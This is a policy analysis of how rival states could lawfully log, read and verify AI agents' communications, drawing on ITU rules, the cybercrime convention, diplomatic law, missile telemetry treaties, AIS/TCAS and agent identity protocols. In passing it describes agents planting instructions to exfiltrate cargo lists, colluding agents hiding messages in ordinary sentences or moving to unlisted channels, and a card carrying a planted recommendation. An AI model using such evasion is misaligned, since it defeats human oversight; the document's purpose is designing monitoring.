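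Members revised the Regulations in Dubai in 2012, but only 89 of 144 delegations signed the new version. China and Russia signed, but the United States and the European Union's members refused, partly because they feared that new provisions on network security and unsolicited messages would bring the internet under government control. Under Article 54 of the Constitution, a revision binds a state only if that state consents. A state that signs and then stays silent for 36 months can count as having consented, but the United States never signed. The 1988 text is therefore the version that the United States shares with China.

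The split over the Dubai text matters less for agents than the dispute suggests. Under that text, members should try to keep international networks secure, which might support cooperation against malicious agents. But it does not cover the content of telecommunications, so it gives no one a right to read the berth negotiation.

### Powers that depend on a crime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, does deal with content. Parties must give their authorities power to collect traffic data (roughly, metadata) in real time, or to make service providers collect it within their existing technical capability. For serious offenses, which each state defines in its own law, the authorities must also be able to intercept content.

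These powers are for criminal investigations and apply to specified communications on the state's own territory, so they would not justify continuous monitoring of all agents. Suppose the port's agent planted instructions in a message and the shipping agent obeyed them by sending confidential cargo lists. American investigators might treat this as illegal access or interference with data. They could have a carrier log the connection and ask China to preserve the port's records before someone deleted them.

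The convention's offenses require intent, however, which makes them hard to apply to what agents do. An employee at the port who told the agent to steal the lists would be a suspect. But if the agent came up with the theft itself while trying to get a good price, it isn't clear that anyone committed a crime, and without a crime the investigators lose their legal basis. Many of the failures that a monitor would most like to catch, including two agents escalating without instructions, raise the same problem.

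Even when a state has a suspect, it may not get help from other states. The convention calls for parties to try to assist each other with real-time collection and leaves the conditions largely to domestic law. A state may also refuse assistance that would harm its sovereignty or security, and China could easily refuse on those grounds if a request involved a state-owned port's data center. Human rights groups, by contrast, worry that governments will use the convention to gather evidence against critics abroad.

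The convention enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification and binds only the states that have joined. China and Russia signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention, from 2001, requires very similar powers, and its members include the United States and Japan but not China or Russia. Washington and Beijing signed a bilateral agreement on legal assistance in 2000, but it too is for criminal cases. One government's police can hardly investigate the other's navy for following orders, so these agreements are unlikely to cover the patrol boats.

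### Agents that carry diplomatic correspondence

A monitor that may lawfully log a shipping company's communications may have to leave an embassy's alone. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, adopted in 1961, requires the host state to permit and protect an embassy's free communication for official purposes. The embassy's official correspondence is inviolable. It may use code or cipher, but it needs the host state's consent to install a radio transmitter.

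If China's embassy in Washington uses an agent to negotiate a visa agreement with a State Department agent, the department can log every message it receives, because it is the intended reader. But the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the FBI from ordering a carrier to copy the embassy agent's exchanges with Beijing. If those exchanges pass through Japan, Article 40 requires Japan to give them the same protection. A joint monitor would need China's consent to inspect the embassy's agent.

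Protection depends on the purpose of the correspondence. Article 27 covers all correspondence relating to the mission and its functions, and Article 3 lists developing economic relations among those functions. Messages from an agent that bargained over port access for the embassy's trade section might therefore qualify, but messages from the port's own agent, run from the port's data center for the port's business, almost certainly would not. A government that wanted to protect a commercial agent's messages would have some incentive to run the agent from an embassy.

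Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a diplomatic bag to bear visible marks, but it doesn't require electronic messages to be marked. If the messages are encrypted, a carrier cannot tell whether agents are negotiating over visas or a ship's berth. Any lawful logging system would therefore need a way for embassies to declare their agents, and a way for the monitor to check that no one else was falsely claiming to be an embassy's agent.

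Agents of two foreign ministries that talk directly, without going through an embassy, may fall outside Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. They might still have some protection from the general principle that states are equals. In 2014, after Australian officers seized papers from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers about an arbitration and future negotiations over the two countries' sea border. The order was provisional and the case ended before a full judgment, so a government could cite it in an argument but not as a settled rule. In practice, states spy on each other's diplomats, and they have good reason to expect that their agents will be spied on too.

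### Doha and the dispute over the ITU's role

ITU members can amend the Constitution at a Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years. The latest met in Doha from November 9 to 27, 2026. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), published three months earlier by a nonprofit that supports open internet standards, anticipated no changes to the Constitution or the Convention. Members instead argued about the resolutions that set the organization's work until 2030.

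CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability and to cooperate more on making submarine cables and other networks resilient. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had resolved their disputes over the internet, and it restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorized users. The announced priorities do not give the ITU power to monitor AI agents.

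The ITU's members adopted their first resolution on AI, *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), on "artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications". The Secretary-General told the ITU's Council in *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) that the organization had more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in development by March 2026. One study group is working on how agents communicate and collaborate, and another on security threats, trust and agent identity. A radio study is looking at AI for automated spectrum monitoring, which might one day help a coast station pick out a patrol boat's transmissions. The ITU's technical standards are recommendations, though, and a company or navy can ignore them unless its own government makes them law.

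The United States wanted a much narrower resolution. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece opposing the US proposal, Anthony Rutkowski reports that the US draft would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Africa's telecommunications union, the European postal and telecommunications conference, Australia and the Arab states submitted more modest changes, as did China, India and Vietnam jointly. The US draft was a reversal of sorts, because the United States had helped write the original resolution, but it had wanted to keep the subject close to networks before. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), from Australia, Canada and the United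 States, proposed AI standards "in support of" telecommunications.

An older dispute about who should run the internet lies behind the drafting. Alexander, a former US official, says the United States and its allies defended a system in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments cooperate, while Russia and China favored control by governments. The Internet Society gives the fullest case for keeping the ITU's role small. Open standards bodies let anyone take part, publish their protocols for free and rely on voluntary adoption, whereas only states can vote at an ITU Plenipotentiary. The society fears that new ITU powers over routing and addresses would centralize control and break up a network that works because everyone can connect to it. It also opposes reopening the 1988 and 2012 Regulations, since this could revive the Dubai split and lead to treaty rules on matters that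 engineers handle better. It accepts ITU studies of AI that stay within the ITU's technical remit. The society has a stake in the result because it is the organizational home of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose standards would face competition.

Supporters of a larger role for the ITU appeal to sovereignty. Governments answer for crime and security on their own territory, and many resent depending on bodies where engineers from rich countries and large companies do most of the work. In the ITU, each state has one vote. Until 2016, critics could also point to the US government's contract with ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names and addresses. Alexander, who managed the end of that arrangement for the US government, argues that ending it undercut the charge of American control. A supporter could add that voluntary standards leave each company free to keep no log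 of agents' communication, while a treaty could require one.

Alexander thinks that the United States has largely won and that the open fight is fading. The Doha results partly support this: an American kept the top job, and Russia won none of the elected posts. But China, like the United States, won seats on both the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. Countries other than Russia and China also want a wider ITU mandate. Two days before the conference, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews the Regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. APT's *New Res (AI)*, an Asia-Pacific proposal for ITU standards on AI safety and trustworthiness, had a Chinese lead, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran.

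Both camps probably exaggerate how much the ITU's mandate matters for monitoring agents. Expanding it would not give the ITU inspectors or decryption keys, and two governments could still make a special arrangement under Article 42 if it were narrowed. The ITU's work on formats and identity could save those governments effort if both were willing to adopt the results.

### What states can do now and what needs an agreement

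States already get most of their power to log and cut domestic traffic from national law. Since 1994, American carriers have had to build networks that allow lawful wiretaps, although they generally don't have to break encryption that a customer applied. In 2021, the US communications regulator cited national security when it revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary to provide service. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep logs for at least six months. These measures apply to the networks that AI agents use, though none was designed for agents.

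| Action | Can a state do it now? | What a new agreement would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Log metadata on its own territory | Yes, under national law | A common format and a minimum period for keeping logs |
| Read content that its own companies hold | Yes, if its courts and laws allow | Rules on what it may share with the rival |
| Cut or suspend agent traffic | Yes, with notice to ITU members if it suspends a service | Reasons for the cut, a time limit and a way to restore contact |
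| Record a rival boat's movements and radio signals | Yes, with its own sensors | An exchange of recordings after an incident |
| Obtain the rival company's log | Only if the other government helps | A duty to preserve and disclose it, even when there is no crime |
| Run a joint relay | Article 42 leaves room for it | A host, an operator and a duty on both sides to use it |
| Inspect an embassy's agent | No, unless the sending state consents | A waiver that covers specified messages |
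| See a rival navy's orders to its boat | No right to them | Disclosure that would not expose the navy's other secrets |

The shipping company's government could therefore already collect half of the evidence about a disputed berth, and the port's government could collect the other half. The two governments would still have to agree to keep it, because the United States has no general law requiring internet companies to retain traffic logs. The American logs could be deleted while the port is still required to store its own.

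## How rivals have agreed to keep machine signals readable

From 1994 to 2009, the United States and Russia gave each other recordings of the signals their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with most of the information needed to decode them. START I, a 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required this exchange. The exchange is the closest arms control precedent for monitoring AI agents, because machines sent the signals and each country had a right to read the other's. That right was hard to define, and the two countries later gave up most of it.

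### What telemetry reveals about a missile

A missile on a test flight measures its acceleration, temperature, fuel pressure and other data. It radios the results to engineers on the ground because they may not recover the missile intact. These transmissions are called telemetry, and a rival with antennas on ships, aircraft or nearby land can record them too.

A missile's acceleration is the most useful measurement for checking a treaty. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust can divide it by the acceleration to get the mass the engine is pushing. Late in the flight, when most of the fuel has burned, much of that mass is the throw-weight, which consists of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. When the device releases a warhead, its engine has less mass to push, so the acceleration rises slightly. The US government's explanation of the START I rules, in the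 Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, lists estimating throw-weight and counting warhead releases, including simulated ones, as the main uses of the acceleration record.

SALT II, the treaty that preceded START I, capped throw-weight and limited how many release maneuvers a missile could perform in a test, including maneuvers that released no warhead. A satellite photograph of a silo can't show a missile's throw-weight or how many release maneuvers it performs.

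### A ban that depended on its effect

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. An agreed interpretation in the treaty (copy online at the Federation of American Scientists) lets each side transmit telemetry as it likes, including in encrypted form, but prohibits "deliberate denial of telemetric information" that impedes verification of the treaty. Roughly, the Soviet Union could encrypt the temperature of a fuel tank but not the acceleration that revealed throw-weight.

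Only the side doing the encrypting knew what it had encrypted. To show that the missing measurements mattered, American officials would have had to list the ones they needed, which would have revealed what they could already collect. By several accounts, Soviet negotiators asked for such a list and the Americans refused.

SALT II sent disputes over encrypted telemetry to a joint commission, where the two governments could only negotiate, so nobody had the authority to settle them. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, although both governments said they would observe it. President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, he cited Soviet encryption of telemetry, a second new type of missile and too many delivery vehicles. The Soviet Union had certainly encrypted telemetry, but it is harder to say whether it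 had broken the treaty's rule on encryption, because both sides kept the evidence that would settle the question secret.

### The duty to broadcast

START I banned the encryption of missile test data, with a few listed exceptions, so the parties mostly no longer had to settle whether encryption impeded verification. Article X of the treaty (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) required a state that tested a missile to broadcast all the measurements the missile took. The state could not encrypt them, jam them or send them in a narrow beam. It also could not "encapsulate" them, which meant recording the data on board and recovering the recording later instead of broadcasting it.

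The testing state still chose what to measure. It could have left out a sensor to withhold data from a rival, but its own engineers would have lost that data too. This drawback probably protected the exchange better than any inspector could have. It may not protect the monitoring of AI agents, because an agent can work well without reporting its progress.

Within 65 days of each flight, the testing state also had to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* lists what the state had to supply so that its rival could decode the bits on each tape: the number of bits in a word and of words in a frame, the position of each measurement within the frame, and any method used to encode or compress the data. The state did not have to say what most of the measurements were, so the rival could find a number on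 the tape without knowing whether it was a temperature or a pressure. The state had to give names and formulas for converting to physical units only for the measurements the treaty was about, which were those needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and warhead release. It did not have to explain how to decode the data that a warhead measured and transmitted itself.

The rules needed a lot of maintenance. The original deadline for the tapes was 50 days. The two countries' playback machines differed, so each had to demonstrate its equipment and let the other acquire it. Later agreements provided for American and Russian technicians to install machines in each other's countries, and for training and spare parts. A state that received an incomplete or unreadable tape could complain, and the other had 30 days to explain or, if possible, send a better copy. This work suggests that both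 governments were really trying to use the tapes.

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate data on up to eleven tests a year, and a test on which it did both counted twice. Encryption was mostly for retired missile types. It could cover only data from the front section, where the warheads sit, after it had separated from the rest of the missile. Encapsulation was mainly for the part of reentry when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds a warhead and blocks its radio. Where possible, the testing state had to broadcast measurements from before and after the blackout. American officials said this would help the other side authenticate the tapes, since a forged tape would have to match the signals that side had picked up with its own antennas.

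An annex to the protocol, *Releasability of Telemetric Information* (U.S. Department of State), also barred each state from publishing the other's telemetry without the other's agreement.

### Why the parties settled for less

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, kept the exchange of telemetry but made it very small. Under Article IX, in the World and Japan Database's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), the parties were to exchange telemetry by mutual agreement, in equal amounts that they would also agree on.

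The telemetry annex, published on a U.S. Department of Defense website, banned encryption only on launches whose data the testing state was willing to consider sharing. On other launches, the state could use "any method" to deny access to the data. The annex excluded data from the warheads. It required a description of the signal's format and encoding but, unlike START I, did not require names and conversion formulas for the most important measurements.

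The two countries could exchange telemetry on up to five launches each a year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, issued yearly by the treaty's joint body, set the number at one per side every year from 2012 to 2019. The exchange was also slow. On April 19, 2016, the commission decided to exchange data from a launch in 2015, and the parties then had 60 days to deliver it. Data from a launch in early January 2015 could therefore have arrived more than 17 months later.

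When the first of these decisions came out, *The Daily Signal*, a conservative American outlet, complained that US negotiators had reduced telemetry from a means of verification to a mere transparency measure. The outlet was right about the change of purpose. A 2010 US treaty document, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the exchange as "for increased transparency". But New START did not limit throw-weight, and it let inspectors visit bases to count the warheads on missiles, so telemetry was much less necessary. The two countries also said in the preamble that they wanted simpler and cheaper verification than under START I. Russia had a further reason to want a small exchange, because it was testing more new missiles than the United States and would have revealed more.

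In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In the Russian view, as described by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the trigger was that the treaty required Russia to report where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. American demands to resume inspections added to the quarrel. Russia had reason to blame the other side, but information that had reassured a rival in peacetime could now help someone choose targets.

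New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). The offer did not include verification, so accepting it would not have restored the exchange of telemetry. Trump called for a new treaty instead (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). China was never a party to any of these agreements, and on the day New START expired its foreign ministry repeated that it would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being. China and the United States would therefore have to create a telemetry rule for their agents without decades of practice between them.

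### The promise not to interfere

A state could check a telemetry tape only against an independent recording, and the treaties protected the antennas that made such recordings. Since 1972, US and Soviet agreements had included a pledge not to interfere with the other side's national technical means, the satellites, antennas and other sensors a state uses to check a treaty without the other's help. The SALT I text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* also includes a promise not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. SALT II, START I and New START repeated both pledges with small changes.

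These promises protected sensors only when a state used them consistently with international law, so they covered satellites but not break-ins at missile factories. Under SALT, the ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and START I allowed ordinary cover at missile bases. SALT II also had the joint commission consider unintended interference, so a government could raise the blinding of a satellite without accusing anyone of an attack.

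The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says both countries relied on the sensors for most of the information they needed. After Russia stopped sharing data, American officials still used these national technical means to judge that it might have gone slightly over New START's warhead limit for parts of 2024.

A similar pledge would work well for the two patrol boats. Each navy could promise not to blind the satellites, ships and aircraft that watched an encounter, or jam the antennas that recorded it. The pledge would do much less for agents that talk over the internet. A telecom carrier can copy encrypted traffic in its own country, but a rival that wants the content usually has to break into an endpoint. No government is likely to promise to tolerate a break-in at its port's data center, even if the intruder claims to be verifying a treaty. If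 an AI treaty copied SALT's exception for existing practices, companies could also argue that the encryption they already used was exempt.

Some proposed AI treaties revive the older rules in another form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the most dangerous AI development. The agreement would support each country's own efforts to gather information and prohibit research that endangers verification. The research ban goes further than a ban on concealment because it would bar a state from developing new ways to hide. But the proposal concerns large training runs, which need thousands of specialized chips, while an agent negotiating over a berth needs very few.

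### Aircraft and ships that announce themselves

Civil aviation and shipping have gone further than arms control in keeping machine signals readable. Machines from rival countries exchange open messages every day, and hardly anyone considers this a concession.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the better model for two agents that have to coordinate. A TCAS unit on an airliner queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes, and the reply contains that aircraft's altitude. If two airliners seem likely to collide within about half a minute, each unit issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the units exchange messages to avoid choosing the same direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule makes the aircraft with the higher address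 number reverse. None of these signals are encrypted, and units on a Chinese airliner and an American one can coordinate without either government taking part.

In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, although their collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) had correctly coordinated instructions for the jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The Russian crew instead obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to descend, while the cargo crew followed TCAS and also descended. Besides a readable and correct exchange between the machines, the people in charge needed to know which instruction took priority. Aviation authorities afterwards made it much clearer that TCAS did.

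Ships under way use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds, and any other ship or coast station can read these signals. The main safety-at-sea convention requires AIS on passenger ships and on larger ships that travel internationally. It exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on noncommercial service, but encourages them to comply as far as is reasonable. The main civil aviation convention similarly doesn't apply to military aircraft, though many military transports carry the collision-avoidance system TCAS anyway.

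After two US destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, the US Navy told its ships to broadcast AIS more often in busy waters, in effect deciding that being seen was sometimes safer. An uncrewed patrol boat in a crowded strait might broadcast for the same reason, but one shadowing a rival probably wouldn't.

Neither AIS nor TCAS has a reliable way to prove who sent a message. In June 2021, faked AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in port at Odesa. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could make nonexistent aircraft appear to TCAS and possibly trigger false instructions to pilots. An uncrewed boat that trusted open messages could be tricked into a dangerous turn, with no one aboard to check them by sight.

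### What changes when the machine is an agent

A missile launch is hard to hide, so each side knew roughly how many tapes to expect from the other. But nobody outside the companies knows how many negotiations their agents conduct. If the Chinese port's agent handled 50 negotiations a day, with 40 messages in each, that port alone would produce 730,000 messages a year. Analysts could read only a sample. Under New START, the testing state chose which launches to share, and the same rule here would let a state leave out anything embarrassing. A joint monitor would need to draw the sample itself from a complete list of conversations. The patrol boats are easier to monitor because both navies, and perhaps a satellite, can see when they meet.

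Speed is an even bigger problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has traditionally considered a treaty verifiable if it is confident it can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. When a country built illegal missiles, its rival had months or years to detect them and respond. Two cyber agents might do their damage before anyone opened the recording, so a START-style exchange would only help investigators work out afterwards what had happened.

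The berth negotiation also differs from telemetry in who the signals are meant for. A missile transmits to its own engineers, and START I let the rival listen in. The shipping company's agent writes to the port's agent, which must be able to read the message for the two to reach a deal. A readability rule would therefore help only a third party, such as a joint monitor. The exchanges between the shipping agent and its model, and between a patrol boat and its headquarters, are closer to telemetry. They are more informative than anything the agents tell each other, and their owners will be much less willing to share them.

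An agent's messages are harder to interpret than telemetry. A rival could use a formula to convert a number in a telemetry frame into an acceleration in meters per second squared, then compare the result with the path its radar had tracked. There is no such formula for working out a government's intention from its agent's sentence. If the port's agent writes that Tuesday will be difficult, it may be refusing, asking for more money or reporting a broken crane. Inconsistency adds to the problem, since in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark the same model often gave a different answer to the same crisis question when asked again. To interpret a message, a monitor may need to know the model version and the instructions behind it, and will still be guessing to some extent. If agents developed their own codes, the monitor would no longer have plain words to work from.

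Readable agent messages would also expose more than readable missile telemetry did. START I's negotiators could separate the data on a missile's throw-weight from most of the data on its warheads, because the measurements sat in different parts of the signal. A single sentence in a negotiation can contain a price, a customer's name and a hint about military cargo. Agent protocols could put a few facts in standard readable fields, such as whether a message is an offer, a refusal or a warning, and encrypt the rest. A monitor could then follow the sequence of offers, refusals and warnings without seeing the price. But an agent could label a threat as an offer, and a monitor who saw only the labels wouldn't know.

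A flat ban on encryption would be a mistake. Reading a missile's telemetry doesn't let anyone steer it, because telemetry only comes down and START I did not open the channels that carry commands up. An AI agent, however, acts on the text it receives, so anyone who could alter an unprotected message could change $18,000 to $81,000 or plant an instruction to send over the cargo lists. A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether it has changed, even if everyone can read it. AIS and TCAS messages have no such signature and can be faked. The agents could also keep their encryption against outsiders and give the monitor a readable copy, which would avoid exposing every negotiation to thieves and third countries.

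### A model clause

No treaty contains a readability clause for AI agents. One that borrowed what worked from the missile treaties and the civil systems might look like this:

1. This clause covers channels that both states have put on a shared list. Each state answers for the agents that its companies and armed forces connect to them.
2. Agents on a listed channel must write in an agreed language or format. Their state must supply any key, glossary or decoding method that the agreed monitor needs.
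3. Agents must sign their messages and may encrypt them against outsiders. No one may use encryption, jamming, hidden content or an unlisted channel to keep a message from the monitor.
4. If either state reports an incident, both must hand over complete recordings of the channel within three days and explain any gaps.
5. Neither state has to disclose an agent's private instructions, its exchanges with its model or military orders. Uncrewed vehicles must broadcast a signed identity and any planned turn when they come within an agreed distance of each other.
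6. Neither state may interfere with sensors that the other lawfully uses to observe a listed channel or an encounter at sea. Neither may publish what it receives without the other's consent.

The clause would work best for the shipping company and the port. They want their messages understood, they have something to lose in a dispute, and each already holds a copy of the conversation. Their main objection would be that others might see their prices. The ban on hidden content would still be hard to enforce. START's monitors could recognize encrypted telemetry because it looked random, but two colluding agents could hide their messages in ordinary English sentences.

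The fifth rule matters most for the patrol boats. Each side could use its own radar to check the identity and turn that a boat broadcast, much as the missile powers checked tapes against what their own antennas had received. The rule wouldn't reveal whether a person had authorized the use of weapons. The states could add a signal for that, but a boat could transmit "human in control" when it wasn't true, and the other side couldn't use radar to check. Since the ITU Constitution leaves military radio almost entirely free, each navy would also be accepting a new duty, and would probably insist on a right to go silent during operations. A silence clause broad enough to satisfy the navies might exempt most of the encounters the rule was meant to cover.

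The clause would fail almost completely for cyber agents. An attacker has no interest in listing the channel it uses to break into a network, and a defender who published its countermeasures would help the attacker. At most, two governments could agree to record encounters between their agents and compare the recordings later, which would require each to admit that its agent had been there.

The list of channels is also a weakness, because an agent could negotiate properly on a listed channel and settle the real terms elsewhere, and neither state could prove that no other channel existed. START I tried to prevent a similar trick by forbidding a warhead to transmit data about the missile's stages, since the rules for warhead data were looser. That worked because a missile has only a few transmitters, whereas an agent with internet access has many ways to send a message.

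A clause that both sides followed for years could still lapse in a crisis. The treaty parties built their exchange around peacetime flight tests, and Russia ended it when the disclosures began to look dangerous in wartime. The states could limit the damage by letting each other suspend the commercial channels while keeping the signals that prevent collisions, which reveal little that radar would not detect.

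## Identifying the agents and keeping a shared record

The model clause would require agents to sign their messages and both states to hand over complete recordings after an incident. A monitor who receives a recording would still have to work out whose agent signed each message, whether that agent had authority to promise anything, and whether any messages are missing. Today's agent protocols help with the signatures but leave authority and record-keeping mostly to the companies that use them.

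### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The port keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software signs an offer with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

The check doesn't show who holds the private key. In A2A, the main evidence of that is the agent card, a short file that an agent's operator publishes at a standard web address so that other agents can find it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in the card. The eight required fields include the agent's name, description and skills. The organization behind the agent, the method of authentication and the card's signature are optional, so a card can be valid without naming anybody responsible for the agent. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the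 protocol, describes the card as "self-asserted" and the only basis for trust in everything that follows.

Signing the card helps somewhat. In the method explained on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, the operator's software arranges the card's contents in a fixed order and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. The software then signs the card, and the verifier fetches the public key from an address given in the signature. If the verifier accepts any address, a forger could write a card in the port's name, sign it with a new key, and point to a server that supplies that key. The verifier therefore needs a list of trusted addresses or a registry that both sides accept.

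A genuine card can also mislead. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labeled 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, included the words "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A signature would have shown only that Einstein's operator wrote that. Finding only 310 cards suggests that few organizations had published them openly by then, although the survey couldn't find agents that companies connect privately, as a port and its customers probably would.

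### Delegation and revocation

If the port's agent promises a berth, the shipping company will want to know that the port authorized the promise. According to *A2ABreak*, A2A authenticates strictly hop by hop, so each agent identifies itself only to the next one. If the shipping company's agent went through a freight broker's agent, the port would know it was dealing with the broker but might never learn whom the broker represented. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of five agent protocols, reports that A2A does not specify the limits of delegated authority or how to revoke a credential.

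*AIP* (2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol in which each agent carries proof of its authority in a token. At the port, the port authority might sign a statement that its operations manager may sell berths. The manager would sign a second statement that the agent may sell them for up to $25,000 each, and the agent would attach both to its offer. If it passed the payment to another agent, it would add a third statement with a tighter limit. The receiver would check every signature back to the port authority's, and refuse the request if someone had revoked a key, if the amount exceeded the limit or if the chain of statements was too long. The token works with both A2A and MCP.

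A state could sign the first statement in such a chain. A foreign ministry might sign for its embassy's agent, so that the embassy could declare the agent without exposing its messages. Electronic passports already work roughly this way. Each state signs the data on its own passports' chips, and a border officer abroad can check the signature without access to that state's database. Rival states could likewise keep separate registries of agents and recognize each other's signatures. No such arrangement is in general use. The *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026) from W3C, which maintains the web's main standards, points out that there is no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, controller and authority before dealing with it.

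Revoking a stolen key is harder between rivals. If someone steals the port's key, the port has to cancel it and every counterpart has to find out. The shipping agent could check the port's registry before each deal, but in a crisis the connection might be down. The agent would then have to either risk turning away the real port or trust a key that may be stolen. Credentials that expire after an hour reduce this risk but don't remove it. The log also needs accurate times, because an offer the port signed at 10:00 should still count if the port revoked the key at 10:05.

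### The protocols and who maintains them

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. By mid-2026 more than 150 organizations supported it, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had built it into their cloud platforms. A2A gives each job a status, such as submitted, working, completed or failed. These statuses would provide a useful outline of a negotiation, but A2A does not require anyone to keep an audit record, according to *AgentRFC*. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists official example extensions for timestamps and for tracing requests, but these are optional.

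MCP, which Anthropic released in 2024, would cover the port's agent looking up a berth schedule, but it wouldn't cover the bargaining and doesn't require an audit record. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is more helpful on one point because it already labels messages as proposals, acceptances, rejections or counteroffers. A monitor could follow those labels even if the prices were encrypted.

China has gone further on identity. On June 26, 2026, its standards administration announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part series on connecting agents. The series introduces a domestic protocol called Agent Interconnection Protocols (also known as AIP, but separate from the token proposal). According to *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), an explanation from China's industry ministry (MIIT), a registration provider verifies each agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique identity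 code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

The series is only guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European standards bodies, reports that the administration plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests and to bring forward standards for auditing agents. China's policy on agents, in a translation edited by Sinocism, also supports mandatory standards in several fields, including transportation. Those transportation standards could easily cover the port.

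SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier. It isn't clear whether this would apply to a shipping company's agent that runs in the United States and only sends messages to a Chinese port. If it did, the company would depend on a Chinese provider, which could suspend its agent during a negotiation. The American effort is at an earlier stage and relies more on industry. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February and asked for comments on a concept paper about ag
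identity and authorization.

Another Chinese project, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), avoids central registration. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) presents this open-source protocol, which began in 2024. ANP gives agents identifiers that their users control with cryptographic keys, and it supports end-to-end encrypted messages. *InterSAGE* (2026) notes that ANP's white paper covers accountability less fully than identity and discovery. A monitor might find that the same ANP key had signed a hundred messages without knowing which company to ask about them.

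Two states can share a record without agreeing on a single protocol. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a registry that works alongside A2A and MCP, with signatures that tie messages and results to a registered agent. Rival states could adopt a similar system, but they would still need to agree on who runs the registry or on how to connect two registries.

### The ITU's focus group

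The ITU launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on July 9, 2026. ITU focus groups do preparatory work for standards and are open to nonmembers. The launch announcement lists Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi as co-chairs (ITU, 2026). Comparin works for the French company Thales, and the parent group's June 2026 summary also lists a vice-chair from Huawei, so at least one large Chinese company is represented in the leadership.

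The terms of reference call for common terminology, designs for agent identity and discovery, and frameworks for establishing and revoking trust. An annex suggests studying what a proof of delegation should contain, what audit trails human oversight requires, and how trust frameworks could work across jurisdictions. But the terms exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital IDs, so the group could describe a good proof of delegation but couldn't write the protocol that carries it or propose that states must keep logs. The narrow scope may have made it easier for members to agree to create the group, given the dispute over the ITU's mandate.

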